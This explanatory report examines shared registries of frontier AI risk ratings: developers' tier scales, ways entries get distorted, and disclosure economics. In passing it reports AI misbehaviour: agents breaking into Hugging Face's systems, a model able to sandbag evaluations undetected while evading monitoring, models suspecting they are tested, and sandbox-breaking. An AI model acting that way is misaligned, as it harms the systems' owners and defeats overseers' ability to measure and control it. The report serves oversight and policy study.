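# Shared registries of AI risk ratings and the incentive to misreport

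## What a shared risk registry is and how its entries can be distorted

A shared registry of AI risk ratings would be a common record in which competing AI companies rate the danger of their own models on one scale, so that readers can compare them. These companies train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and sell access to them or release them. They already rate their own models, but each company writes its own scale and decides what follows from a high rating. Readers might not be able to trust the ratings in a shared registry, because developers could have an incentive to report low ones. A high rating can oblige a developer to delay a release or pay for more protection, while a competitor that reports a lower rating for a similar model goes ahead.

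The usual rating is a risk tier, a named level of danger that triggers set safeguards. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by an Oxford institute, bases its definition on expected harm. A tier groups systems by the harm they might do and fixes in advance how the developer must respond. Safeguards limit misuse or theft of a model, and include filters on dangerous requests, limits on access, and security around the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief needs to run a copy). The natural place to look for a tier is the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes uneven uptake of such documents and adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people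 could misuse their systems.

A tier is a self-rating if the developer gives it to its own model, and an outside rating if it comes from a body that does not make the model.

A shared registry puts the entries of several competing firms on one scale, and those firms may be among its readers. The policy literature mostly uses "registry" for something else. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a central database of frontier models that a national government runs and developers report to, much like the US Food and Drug Administration's registers of drugs and medical devices.

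### Four things a rating can describe

"How dangerous is this model?" has at least four answers, and they can point in different directions.

A risk rating can describe a model's dangerous capabilities, meaning what it could help someone do without safeguards, or the risk that remains after safeguards in the form the developer releases. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, separates the two. A developer first checks whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and only then asks whether safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough to train it further or deploy it. The remaining risk also depends on the type of release, so a model kept on a company's own servers can deserve a very different rating for remaining risk from the same model with freely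 downloadable weights, even though the capabilities are identical.

A rating can also describe a single flaw, typically a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. This kind of rating is called a severity score. Anthropic published a draft severity scale in 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum later published its own. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that in the Forum's draft, a jailbreak gets a zero for capability gain if the attacker could already do as much with other tools. A technique that removes every safeguard from a weak model can therefore still get a zero on that count. Because the score measures what the flaw gives an attacker, it is a poor guide to how well the developer built its defences.

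Finally, a rating can describe the developer rather than a particular model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)*, for example, assesses companies' written safety frameworks. A company with excellent procedures may well own the most dangerous model on the market.

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, file in a register that has a single "risk" column with levels from 1 to 4. Alder's model has level 4 capabilities, but strong filters reduce the remaining risk to 2, so Alder enters 2. Birch's model has level 2 capabilities and hardly any filters, and Birch also enters 2. Both entries are honest, but the register is misleading because readers will take the two models for equals. If someone steals both sets of weights, the filters that run on Alder's servers stay behind, and the thief has one level 4 system and one level 2 system. If someone publishes a jailbreak that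 defeats all of Alder's filters, Alder's remaining risk jumps to 4, while Birch's cannot rise above 2. Caputo and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that attackers could remove or get round safeguards, and that some highly capable systems might therefore belong in an unacceptable tier whatever protections a developer adds.

Official texts do not settle which of these a tier should measure. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (2025)*, calls for tiers defined by capability but lets signatories add a model's propensities, risk estimates or "other suitable metrics". The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* compares developers' own frameworks and shows that they cover similar risks with different tiers. A common register would have to choose what each column measures and require everyone to use that measure.

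### What a register would be for

The simplest use of a shared registry is to compare models. A bank or hospital choosing between two models could see which developer rated its model as more dangerous. Regulators could ask why two developers with similar test results filed different risk tiers.

Adding up the entries is harder and probably more important. Caputo and colleagues point out that discussion tends to examine one company's process at a time, whereas society accepts the risk from all the companies together. Suppose five developers each run a model with an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If every developer understates its risk as 0.5%, a reader of the register would calculate about 2.5%, half the true total, even though no single entry looks outrageous. Tier names such as "High" can't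 be added at all. The sum needs numbers for the risk after safeguards, and Caputo and colleagues concede that these are very hard to estimate for some harms, such as loss of control over an AI system. Independence is also a generous assumption, since one jailbreak may work on several models at once.

A register could also help match safeguards to danger. If everyone who trains a model with a given capability gives it the same rating, an auditor can check whether each model has the safeguards appropriate to that level. The register would need to rate capability alone and list safeguards in a separate column, because a rating already lowered to account for safeguards can't be used to decide which ones the model needs.

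The last purpose of a registry is to warn others. McKernon and colleagues want a register to let governments share information quickly across borders when something unforeseen happens. Warnings can also help rival developers. If one developer finds that its new model can do something alarming, the others have a reason to test theirs. A warning loses most of its value if it arrives after a competitor has released its model, so for this purpose the filing date matters about as much as the risk level.

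### Who rates, who sees, what it costs, who checks

Anyone designing a risk register, for AI or any other field, has to answer four questions, and the register's exposure to false entries depends largely on the answers.

Ratings can come from developers or from outside raters. Developers know their models best. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that developers have technical expertise and are close to the technology, but add that a company may avoid proper risk management when it hurts its ability to compete, and that this pressure is greatest for the top systems. An outside rater has less to gain from a low risk rating, but also has less access to the model.

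A registry's ratings might be visible to a company's rivals, a government office, customers or everyone. Honest reporting does the company less harm when the entry is confidential, because the rating won't alarm customers or attract press coverage. But fewer people can notice if a confidential entry is false.

How much a bad rating costs a developer depends a good deal on how risk tiers are tied to safeguards. Caputo and colleagues describe two arrangements. In the first, a regulator attaches fixed safeguards to each tier, whatever they cost. A developer whose model tests slightly above a boundary then has a strong reason to find that it was slightly below, because crossing the boundary brings the full cost of the next tier's safeguards. In the second, developers choose their own mix of safeguards, as long as the remaining risk falls to an acceptable level. This removes some of the jump in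 cost at the boundary, but developers now gain by exaggerating how much each safeguard achieves. If a filter costs $500,000 and cuts successful misuse by 10%, claiming 30% may spare the company from buying two more filters.

An auditor, a government laboratory, rival companies or someone else might check a registry's entries, or the entries might go unchecked. Caputo and colleagues think that auditors and government mandates would make corner-cutting less likely but wouldn't end it, and they warn that the companies might capture their auditors.

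In McKernon and colleagues' proposal, developers supply the information, a government holds it in some confidence and oversees the register directly, and no licence depends on what an entry contains. Companies that do not comply are fined a share of their annual turnover. A developer in such a scheme has a strong reason to file and little direct reason to file a low rating, though it might still fear what the government will do with a high one.

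### How developers could distort their entries

A firm under-rates a model when it enters a lower level of danger than its own evidence supports. Suppose Alder's scale puts a model at level 3 once it doubles the number of novices who complete a dangerous laboratory task. In Alder's trial, 5 of 40 people succeed without the model and 12 of 40 succeed with it, which is more than double. Alder then repeats the trial with a shorter time limit, and 5 people succeed without the model and 8 with it. It enters level 2 in the registry and mentions only the second trial.

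A developer can also distort an entry without meeting this definition. If Alder never tests its model hard, it never holds the evidence that would contradict a low entry. Capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, as Caputo and colleagues note, so a lazy test understates the model's capabilities, which suits Alder. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that seven of twelve published policies include provisions on drawing out a model's full capabilities. Caputo and colleagues propose a safety buffer, a margin of error that puts borderline models in the higher tier, and they would make it larger where measurement is worse. The buffer is a sensible remedy for honest uncertainty, but it does much less against a developer that picks its tests, because the developer can pick ones that produce results below the buffer.

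Withholding means leaving an entry out or filing it late. Birch finishes its tests in March, releases the model in April and files in September, when a successor is about to replace it. The entry is accurate but too late to be useful. McKernon and colleagues would require registration before public deployment and a review of each entry twice a year. This would address Birch's delay but wouldn't cover a model that a developer uses only inside the company. An entry can also become outdated. A new jailbreak may push a released model into a higher tier, and a firm that doesn't report this is withholding even if it has missed no deadline. A company can also avoid filing if its model falls outside the definition of "frontier".

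Redefining the scale is harder to catch, because the developer doesn't have to say anything false. Suppose Alder's level 3 covers any model that raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by 10 percentage points over the tools available in 2023. Alder changes "available in 2023" to "available today". Five developers then release models one after another, each adding 6 points to what the previous one made possible. None of the models reaches level 3, even though the novice's chance has risen by 30 points. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and acknowledges that the choice of baseline is still an open question. It also gives a legitimate argument for a moving baseline, which is that a developer that keeps to a fixed standard while others ignore it may fall behind without making anyone safer.

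The same report describes clauses that, as of 2025, let OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reconsider their own safeguards if a rival went ahead without comparable ones. OpenAI and Anthropic attached conditions, including that their protections stay stronger than the rival's. A shared registry would supply information that these clauses depend on. An honest entry showing a competitor at the same tier with weaker safeguards would also give a company a reason to relax its own. At a minimum, each entry would need to list the scale version and baseline date so that readers could tell whether a lower rating reflected a safer model or a looser definition.

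Developers can also have incentives to rate risks too high. Overstating danger can advertise capability. Birch files its new model at level 4 for hacking ability, on evidence that supports level 3, and its sales staff tell banks that only the most powerful model on the market earned that rating. Overstatement can also lead to rules that burden rivals. Birch already has expensive security, so it uses its level 4 filing to argue that lawmakers should require such security of every developer, knowing that a smaller competitor that gives its weights away cannot comply. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports similar worries that the industry's planned standards body could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. Those worries are about who writes the standards, and are not evidence that anyone has inflated a rating. Overstatement is also hard to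 police, because it looks like caution from outside, and developers are supposed to round up when they apply a safety buffer. One partial test is whether the developer takes on the burdens of the higher tier or only gets the publicity.

### Whether such a register exists

News searches up to 4 December 2026 found no register of frontier model risk tiers shared between developers, though a private one could exist.

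Several related projects exist or are planned. The Forum's draft jailbreak scale, which is open for comment until 21 December, rates flaws rather than models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body, first reported in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, lists its expected work as standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors, but does not list a common record of tiers.

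The joint pledges of late 2026 do not fill the gap either. According to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, the White House commitment covers internal controls, a team to carry them out, an outside auditor and a board committee. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported the newest pledge, a set of ten principles for responsible development, on 4 December. The Paris call for AI safety and security is the closest to a register. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of their frontier models and to develop common technical standards. In November it was unclear how anyone would enforce this, and Google and Meta had not signed.

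## How AI developers rate their own models

Developers set out their rating scales in safety frameworks, published policies on how they test their models for severe dangers and respond to any they find. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in December 2025. According to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine define capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set them for halting development. Most cover the same dangers, chiefly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. But the companies use different levels and keep revising them.

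### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High in one of these if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented one. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI used to have "low" and "medium" levels, but removed them because they did not affect its decisions. A registry that copied OpenAI's labels would therefore have no rating to enter for a model below High.

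In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a goal. OpenAI rates self-improvement by a model's effect on the company's own research. A model is High if it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and Critical if, for instance, it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it needed in 2024.

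OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model and decides in advance which scores suggest that the model has reached a capability threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which weighs them with any other evidence and can ask for a deeper study. The panel then makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leadership may accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable ones are available. OpenAI therefore controls every step of the rating, and it also bears the consequences if the rating is high.

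If a model is rated High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it and tighter security during development. If the rating is Critical, OpenAI must protect the model during development even if it never plans to release it. It must also halt development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet written that standard and expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

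### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic built its original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments. If a model passed a capability level, the company would bring in stricter safeguards. The policy has changed many times since, and the current version, 3.3, dates from May 2026.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to an online summary, *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, with potentially catastrophic results. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that a model now reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research, which it reworded in April 2026 to make clear that AI must double the overall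 rate of progress in AI capabilities, not just the productivity of its researchers.

Anthropic makes these decisions itself and explains them in system cards and in Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months, according to AINews. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewer, according to Anthropic (2026).

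In practice, CB-1 leads to real-time filters on requests and answers, controls on who can be exempted from them, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security around the model's weights.

### Google DeepMind's levels and xAI's benchmarks

Google DeepMind rates its models against critical capability levels. To define a level, it traces a foreseeable path from a model to severe harm and identifies the minimum capabilities the model would need to cause that harm without safeguards. The levels cover misuse, machine learning research and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The misuse levels include harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's framework leaves out. Google decides internally whether a model has reached a level and whether its safeguards are good enough for release.

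xAI, the developer of Grok, relies much more on benchmark scores in its framework than most other developers do. Such scores suit a shared registry because an outsider with the same questions and the same model can repeat the test. But a score of 62% on a biology exam doesn't show whether a novice could finish the laboratory work with the model's help.

### One biological danger on three scales

The lower biological thresholds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind look similar at first glance. "CBRN" in Google's label stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

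| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it | No date given |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, in Google's reference scenarios | No generative AI |

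Suppose Alder's new model teaches novices to produce a known agent but doesn't help them spread it. The model is High under OpenAI's wording because novices can now create the threat. It doesn't reach CB-1, which also requires deployment. Its rating on Google's scale depends on expected harm. Say five small groups attempt an attack each year, each with a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. If these groups fail because the agent is hard to spread, their chance stays at 1%, so Alder's model adds no expected deaths and doesn't reach level 1.

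Birch's model doesn't help novices and can't help anyone make an agent. It does help trained groups with modest budgets plan an attack with an agent they already have, which raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. That adds 5 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year. Google would probably put the model at level 1, although it gives no figure for "severe". Birch's model doesn't reach the OpenAI or Anthropic thresholds as they are worded. So Alder's model ranks as more dangerous on OpenAI's scale and Birch's on Google's, even though nobody misreported a result.

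Real raters would use judgement and might round both models up. Still, matching the labels wouldn't solve the problem, because the same word can mean different things. Microsoft and OpenAI both have a level called Critical. A model reaches Microsoft's by making it much easier for a low-skilled person to develop and deliver a known weapon, which OpenAI would call High. At the upper levels, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can carry out the whole production of a known, regulated agent without human help, whereas CB-2 covers only novel weapons.

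### What the ratings of 2025 and 2026 cost

OpenAI's first High ratings were precautions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a browser and other tools, as High in biology and chemistry without firm evidence that it met the threshold for that rating. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The burden in both cases was mainly extra safeguards.

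On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra and was pausing any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By 18 August, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

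OpenAI also attributed the slowdown to the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two-week pause came after that break-in, and OpenAI might well have ordered it without any rating. But the requirement to monitor all of Astra's tool use followed directly from the August assessment.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, two days before OpenAI released the model. In expert tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards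 might also slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to security.

OpenAI delayed parts of the work, continued on a smaller scale under tighter controls, and then judged the safeguards sufficient. This may have complied with the rule to halt development, but the April 2025 framework contained no Critical standard, so outsiders had nothing written in advance to check the judgement against. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out its response to Critical models.

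The next Critical rating burdened OpenAI much less. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported in late October that OpenAI had released Terra to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users at half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI suggested using Terra to read invoices and kept the protections it had built for Astra. The burden of a rating therefore falls mostly on the first model to reach a level, and the temptation to under-rate is strongest when a developer is just below a new threshold with no safeguards ready.

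A model's risk tier doesn't determine whether it is released. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra while Terra was on general sale. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that Astra needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1 in spring 2026. In September, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 was past CB-1 but short of CB-2, and in November it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also short of CB-2. The blogger thezvi quotes the system card's evidence for the November decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the test teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company knows what score would have reversed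 it.

He did not accept Anthropic's rating for automated research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The central estimate is close to the threshold, which is defined as a doubling. However, the estimate concerned a later internal model, and faster research doesn't necessarily produce equally faster progress in capabilities. The estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic under-rated the model, but it is a reason to doubt that anyone could be confident of a rating below the threshold.

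Anthropic's biological and cyber safeguards hurt its business mainly by blocking requests. It sells the same underlying model as Mythos to organisations it has vetted and as Fable, with stricter filters, to everyone else. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further drop of about 40% in biology blocks between Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as those in 5.1. If so, the same risk rating now results in fewer blocked requests with no loss of protection, but customers can notice the drop in blocks much more easily than they can check the robustness.

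### Whether developers have relaxed their rules

A company misreports if it enters a result below a threshold when its evidence points above it. Publicly moving the threshold can also lower the rating in a register, but that is a rule change, and readers can find it by comparing versions of the rules. Misreporting may leave no public trace. The record of 2025 and 2026 contains many rule changes, some missing documents and a few admitted lapses, but no proven case of a developer knowingly filing a false tier.

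OpenAI's clause on rivals lets it adjust its own requirements only after it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support this last claim. OpenAI reasons that a dangerous system already on the market raises the background risk and limits how much good its own precautions can do.

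These are serious conditions, and OpenAI announced no such adjustment in its August and September posts on Astra. The clause also changes only the safeguards, not the rating. Its weakness is that only OpenAI decides whether the conditions hold. If every developer adopted the same clause, each could end up only slightly safer than the least safe developer, however unsafe that developer had become.

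Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Under version 2.2, the company could deploy a model only if the model was well below the next threshold or already had the required safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which is much weaker than a promise to pause.

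Anthropic argued for the rewrite on the grounds that thresholds had become hard to measure, particularly in biology. Two weeks earlier it had admitted that ruling out its threshold for automated research required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also wanted to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, which would need governments to coordinate. It published Risk Reports and a roadmap of dated goals in place of the old pledge. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it completed one of these goals, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. The roadmap is easier to check than "adequate safeguards" was, but it doesn't replace a promise to stop. A register that defined a tier by that promise would have had to redefine the tier immediately.

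Smaller edits can affect a rating just as much. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its stricter security standard had to cover. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its CB-2 weapons threshold, which had described help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it appears to raise the threshold, because a model could greatly speed up a competent team and still not replace the best specialists in the world. In the tests of Mythos 5.2, 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. That result might have counted under the old wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does list its changes to both the weapons threshold and the research threshold.

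OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and moved the subject to its usage rules and misuse investigations. In a shared register, OpenAI's entry for persuasion would have gone blank while Google continued to fill in its own.

Some system cards came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card some weeks later. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned no card for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 without a card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. A draft of that framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded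 them. The final version, published a month after Grok 4's release, omitted the thresholds. None of this required a false rating, but xAI never published a rating for Grok 4 on its original scale.

Anthropic has reported some lapses of its own. In 2024 it acknowledged that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse. In August 2026 it disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its own February verdict, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This case shows that a register that lists safeguards can be wrong for months because the developer doesn't know that a filter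 is off. The public learned of the lapse from the company.

### How much the frameworks commit developers to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit SaferAI, assessed twelve companies' written commitments against 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers first scored the commitments from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary), and two more reviewed the scores for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

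Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and OpenAI was second at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 51%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry.

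It is easy to read too much into these scores. The benchmark is deliberately demanding for a young industry, and the criteria test whether a company has made a promise, so a company can earn credit for having a threshold even if it is set far too high. The study graded companies' documents, not their conduct. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Meta finished just above Google DeepMind, but two other assessments that look at wider evidence put Google DeepMind ahead. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, which predates the rewrite. The more useful finding for a registry is that readers often can't tell from a framework what the company would have to do, so they can't tell whether a filed rating had the consequences it should have had.

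### "Cannot rule out" and the charge of marketing

A rating of "cannot rule out" depends on the developer's evidence as well as on the model. The developer has not shown that the model crossed the threshold, but it also can't show that the model is below it, so it applies the stricter safeguards. Astra had this rating for 25 days before OpenAI decided that the model met the Critical threshold.

This practice works against under-rating, because the developer has to justify the lower level. It is also becoming harder to avoid. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than its other recent models did. A low score from such a model is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.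 The drawback for a register is that proven dangers and unresolved doubts get the same label. Each entry should record which one applies, because a rival would want to know this when deciding whether to test its own model for the same ability.

Some people also suspect that high ratings are advertising. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in a reply to a critic that one could suggest ulterior motives for each of the company's costly safety decisions, including a delay to Mythos and very aggressive biology filters. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi saw no schemes behind these decisions but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced several of them.

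The charge is more plausible for cybersecurity than for biology. Security teams pay to find unknown flaws, so a Critical cyber rating also advertises the model's usefulness to them. Few customers want a model because it could help to make a weapon, and Anthropic has repeatedly declined to claim CB-2. Developers have also accepted delays, restricted access and blocked requests along with their high ratings, and publicity alone seems a poor explanation for that. However, the companies themselves supply most of the figures on these burdens.

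In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to work on safety and security. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of doing so as a reason for shared standards. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

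## What economic theory predicts about honest reporting between rivals

A developer that files a risk rating knows more about its model than anyone who reads the rating. Economists have long studied such situations, mostly in markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Some of their results are encouraging for a shared registry because they show that, under certain conditions, every firm except the worst voluntarily discloses what it knows. But AI developers meet only some of those conditions, and the results are much less encouraging for rivals that can't check each other's claims.

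### Why silence looks like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller can't lie on the label but can be vague. If the label reads "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. The buyer takes a blank label to mean that the box is empty. Since buyers assume the lowest number that fits the label, the seller does best by printing the true number.

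Economists call this process unraveling. Suppose five developers have one model each, and there is one model at each danger level from 1 to 5. Each developer knows its own model's level, wants to look safe, and can either publish the true level or say nothing. Readers know how the levels are distributed, but not which model has which level.

If all five developers stay silent, readers assume every model has the average rating, 3. This makes models 1 and 2 look worse than they are, so their developers disclose. The undisclosed ratings are now 3, 4 and 5, which average 4, so the developer of model 3 discloses too. The last two average 4.5, so the developer of model 4 also discloses. Only the developer of model 5 is still silent, and readers can infer that its rating is 5.

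Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches a similar result for a salesman who can hide data about a product but can't falsify it. If communication is free and buyers can tell when he is withholding data, they adopt "extreme skepticism" and his best response is to show everything. If they can't tell, he shows only the favourable data. Registry users likewise can't tell when a developer has run two trials and reported only the reassuring one, unless the registry also lists every trial the developer started.

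The argument for unraveling therefore holds only if readers can verify the firm's claims, disclosure costs nothing, and readers know that the firm has the information. Grossman's example of an easily verified claim is the weight of a diamond. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world is much harder to verify, partly because it isn't clear what "best" means. A repeatable benchmark score is like the diamond's weight, but a risk tier is closer to the doctor's claim because it depends on which tests the developer chose and how its staff interpreted them.

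Grossman also suggests a remedy for claims that are hard to verify. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily tell when it breaks down, so a warranty against breakdowns can replace a guarantee of quality. A developer could promise to pay compensation if its level 2 model turned out to be dangerous. But the worst harms could cost more than the company owns. A workable promise would have to cover something smaller and earlier, such as outside testers finding a level 4 ability within a year of release.

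### Reasons to stay silent

Disclosing information usually does a company some harm. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, disclosure hurts the company, for example because competitors can use the information, so a manager discloses only news good enough to outweigh the harm. Suppose that publishing a rating hurts each of the five developers as much as looking 1.2 levels more dangerous. The developers of models 1 and 2 still disclose. The other three models average 4, so readers will assume a 4 if the developer of model 3 stays silent. Publishing its rating would leave it as badly off as looking like a 4.2, so it doesn't publish. Unraveling stops there, and readers can't tell models 3, 4 and 5 apart.

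For AI developers, much of the burden comes from receiving a high rating. If only developers that file bear that burden, the unreported models will tend to be the dangerous ones. Some developers may also want a high cybersecurity rating as advertising, so readers can't be sure whether a developer that doesn't file is hiding a dangerous model or a disappointing one.

Ronald Dye's 1985 model drops a different assumption, that everyone knows the firm has the information. Suppose five of ten developers have tested their AI models and found danger levels of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The other five have not tested, and their models average 3. The developers that found levels 1, 2 and 3 disclose their results. Those that found levels 4 and 5 can stay silent, because outsiders can't distinguish them from the five that didn't test. Outsiders therefore judge each silent model by the average for all seven,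 which is (5 × 3 + 4 + 5) ÷ 7, or about 3.4.

Developers of frontier models certainly do some testing, so readers are mostly unsure which tests a developer ran and how hard it tried. Requiring developers to publish every result would stop them from hiding bad ones, but it could also discourage testing. In the example, a developer that can keep its results secret gains by testing, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. If it has to publish every result, it gains nothing on average and still pays for the tests. A duty to publish results therefore works best alongside a duty to run the tests.

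Unraveling also depends on readers drawing the right conclusion from silence, and people often don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback.

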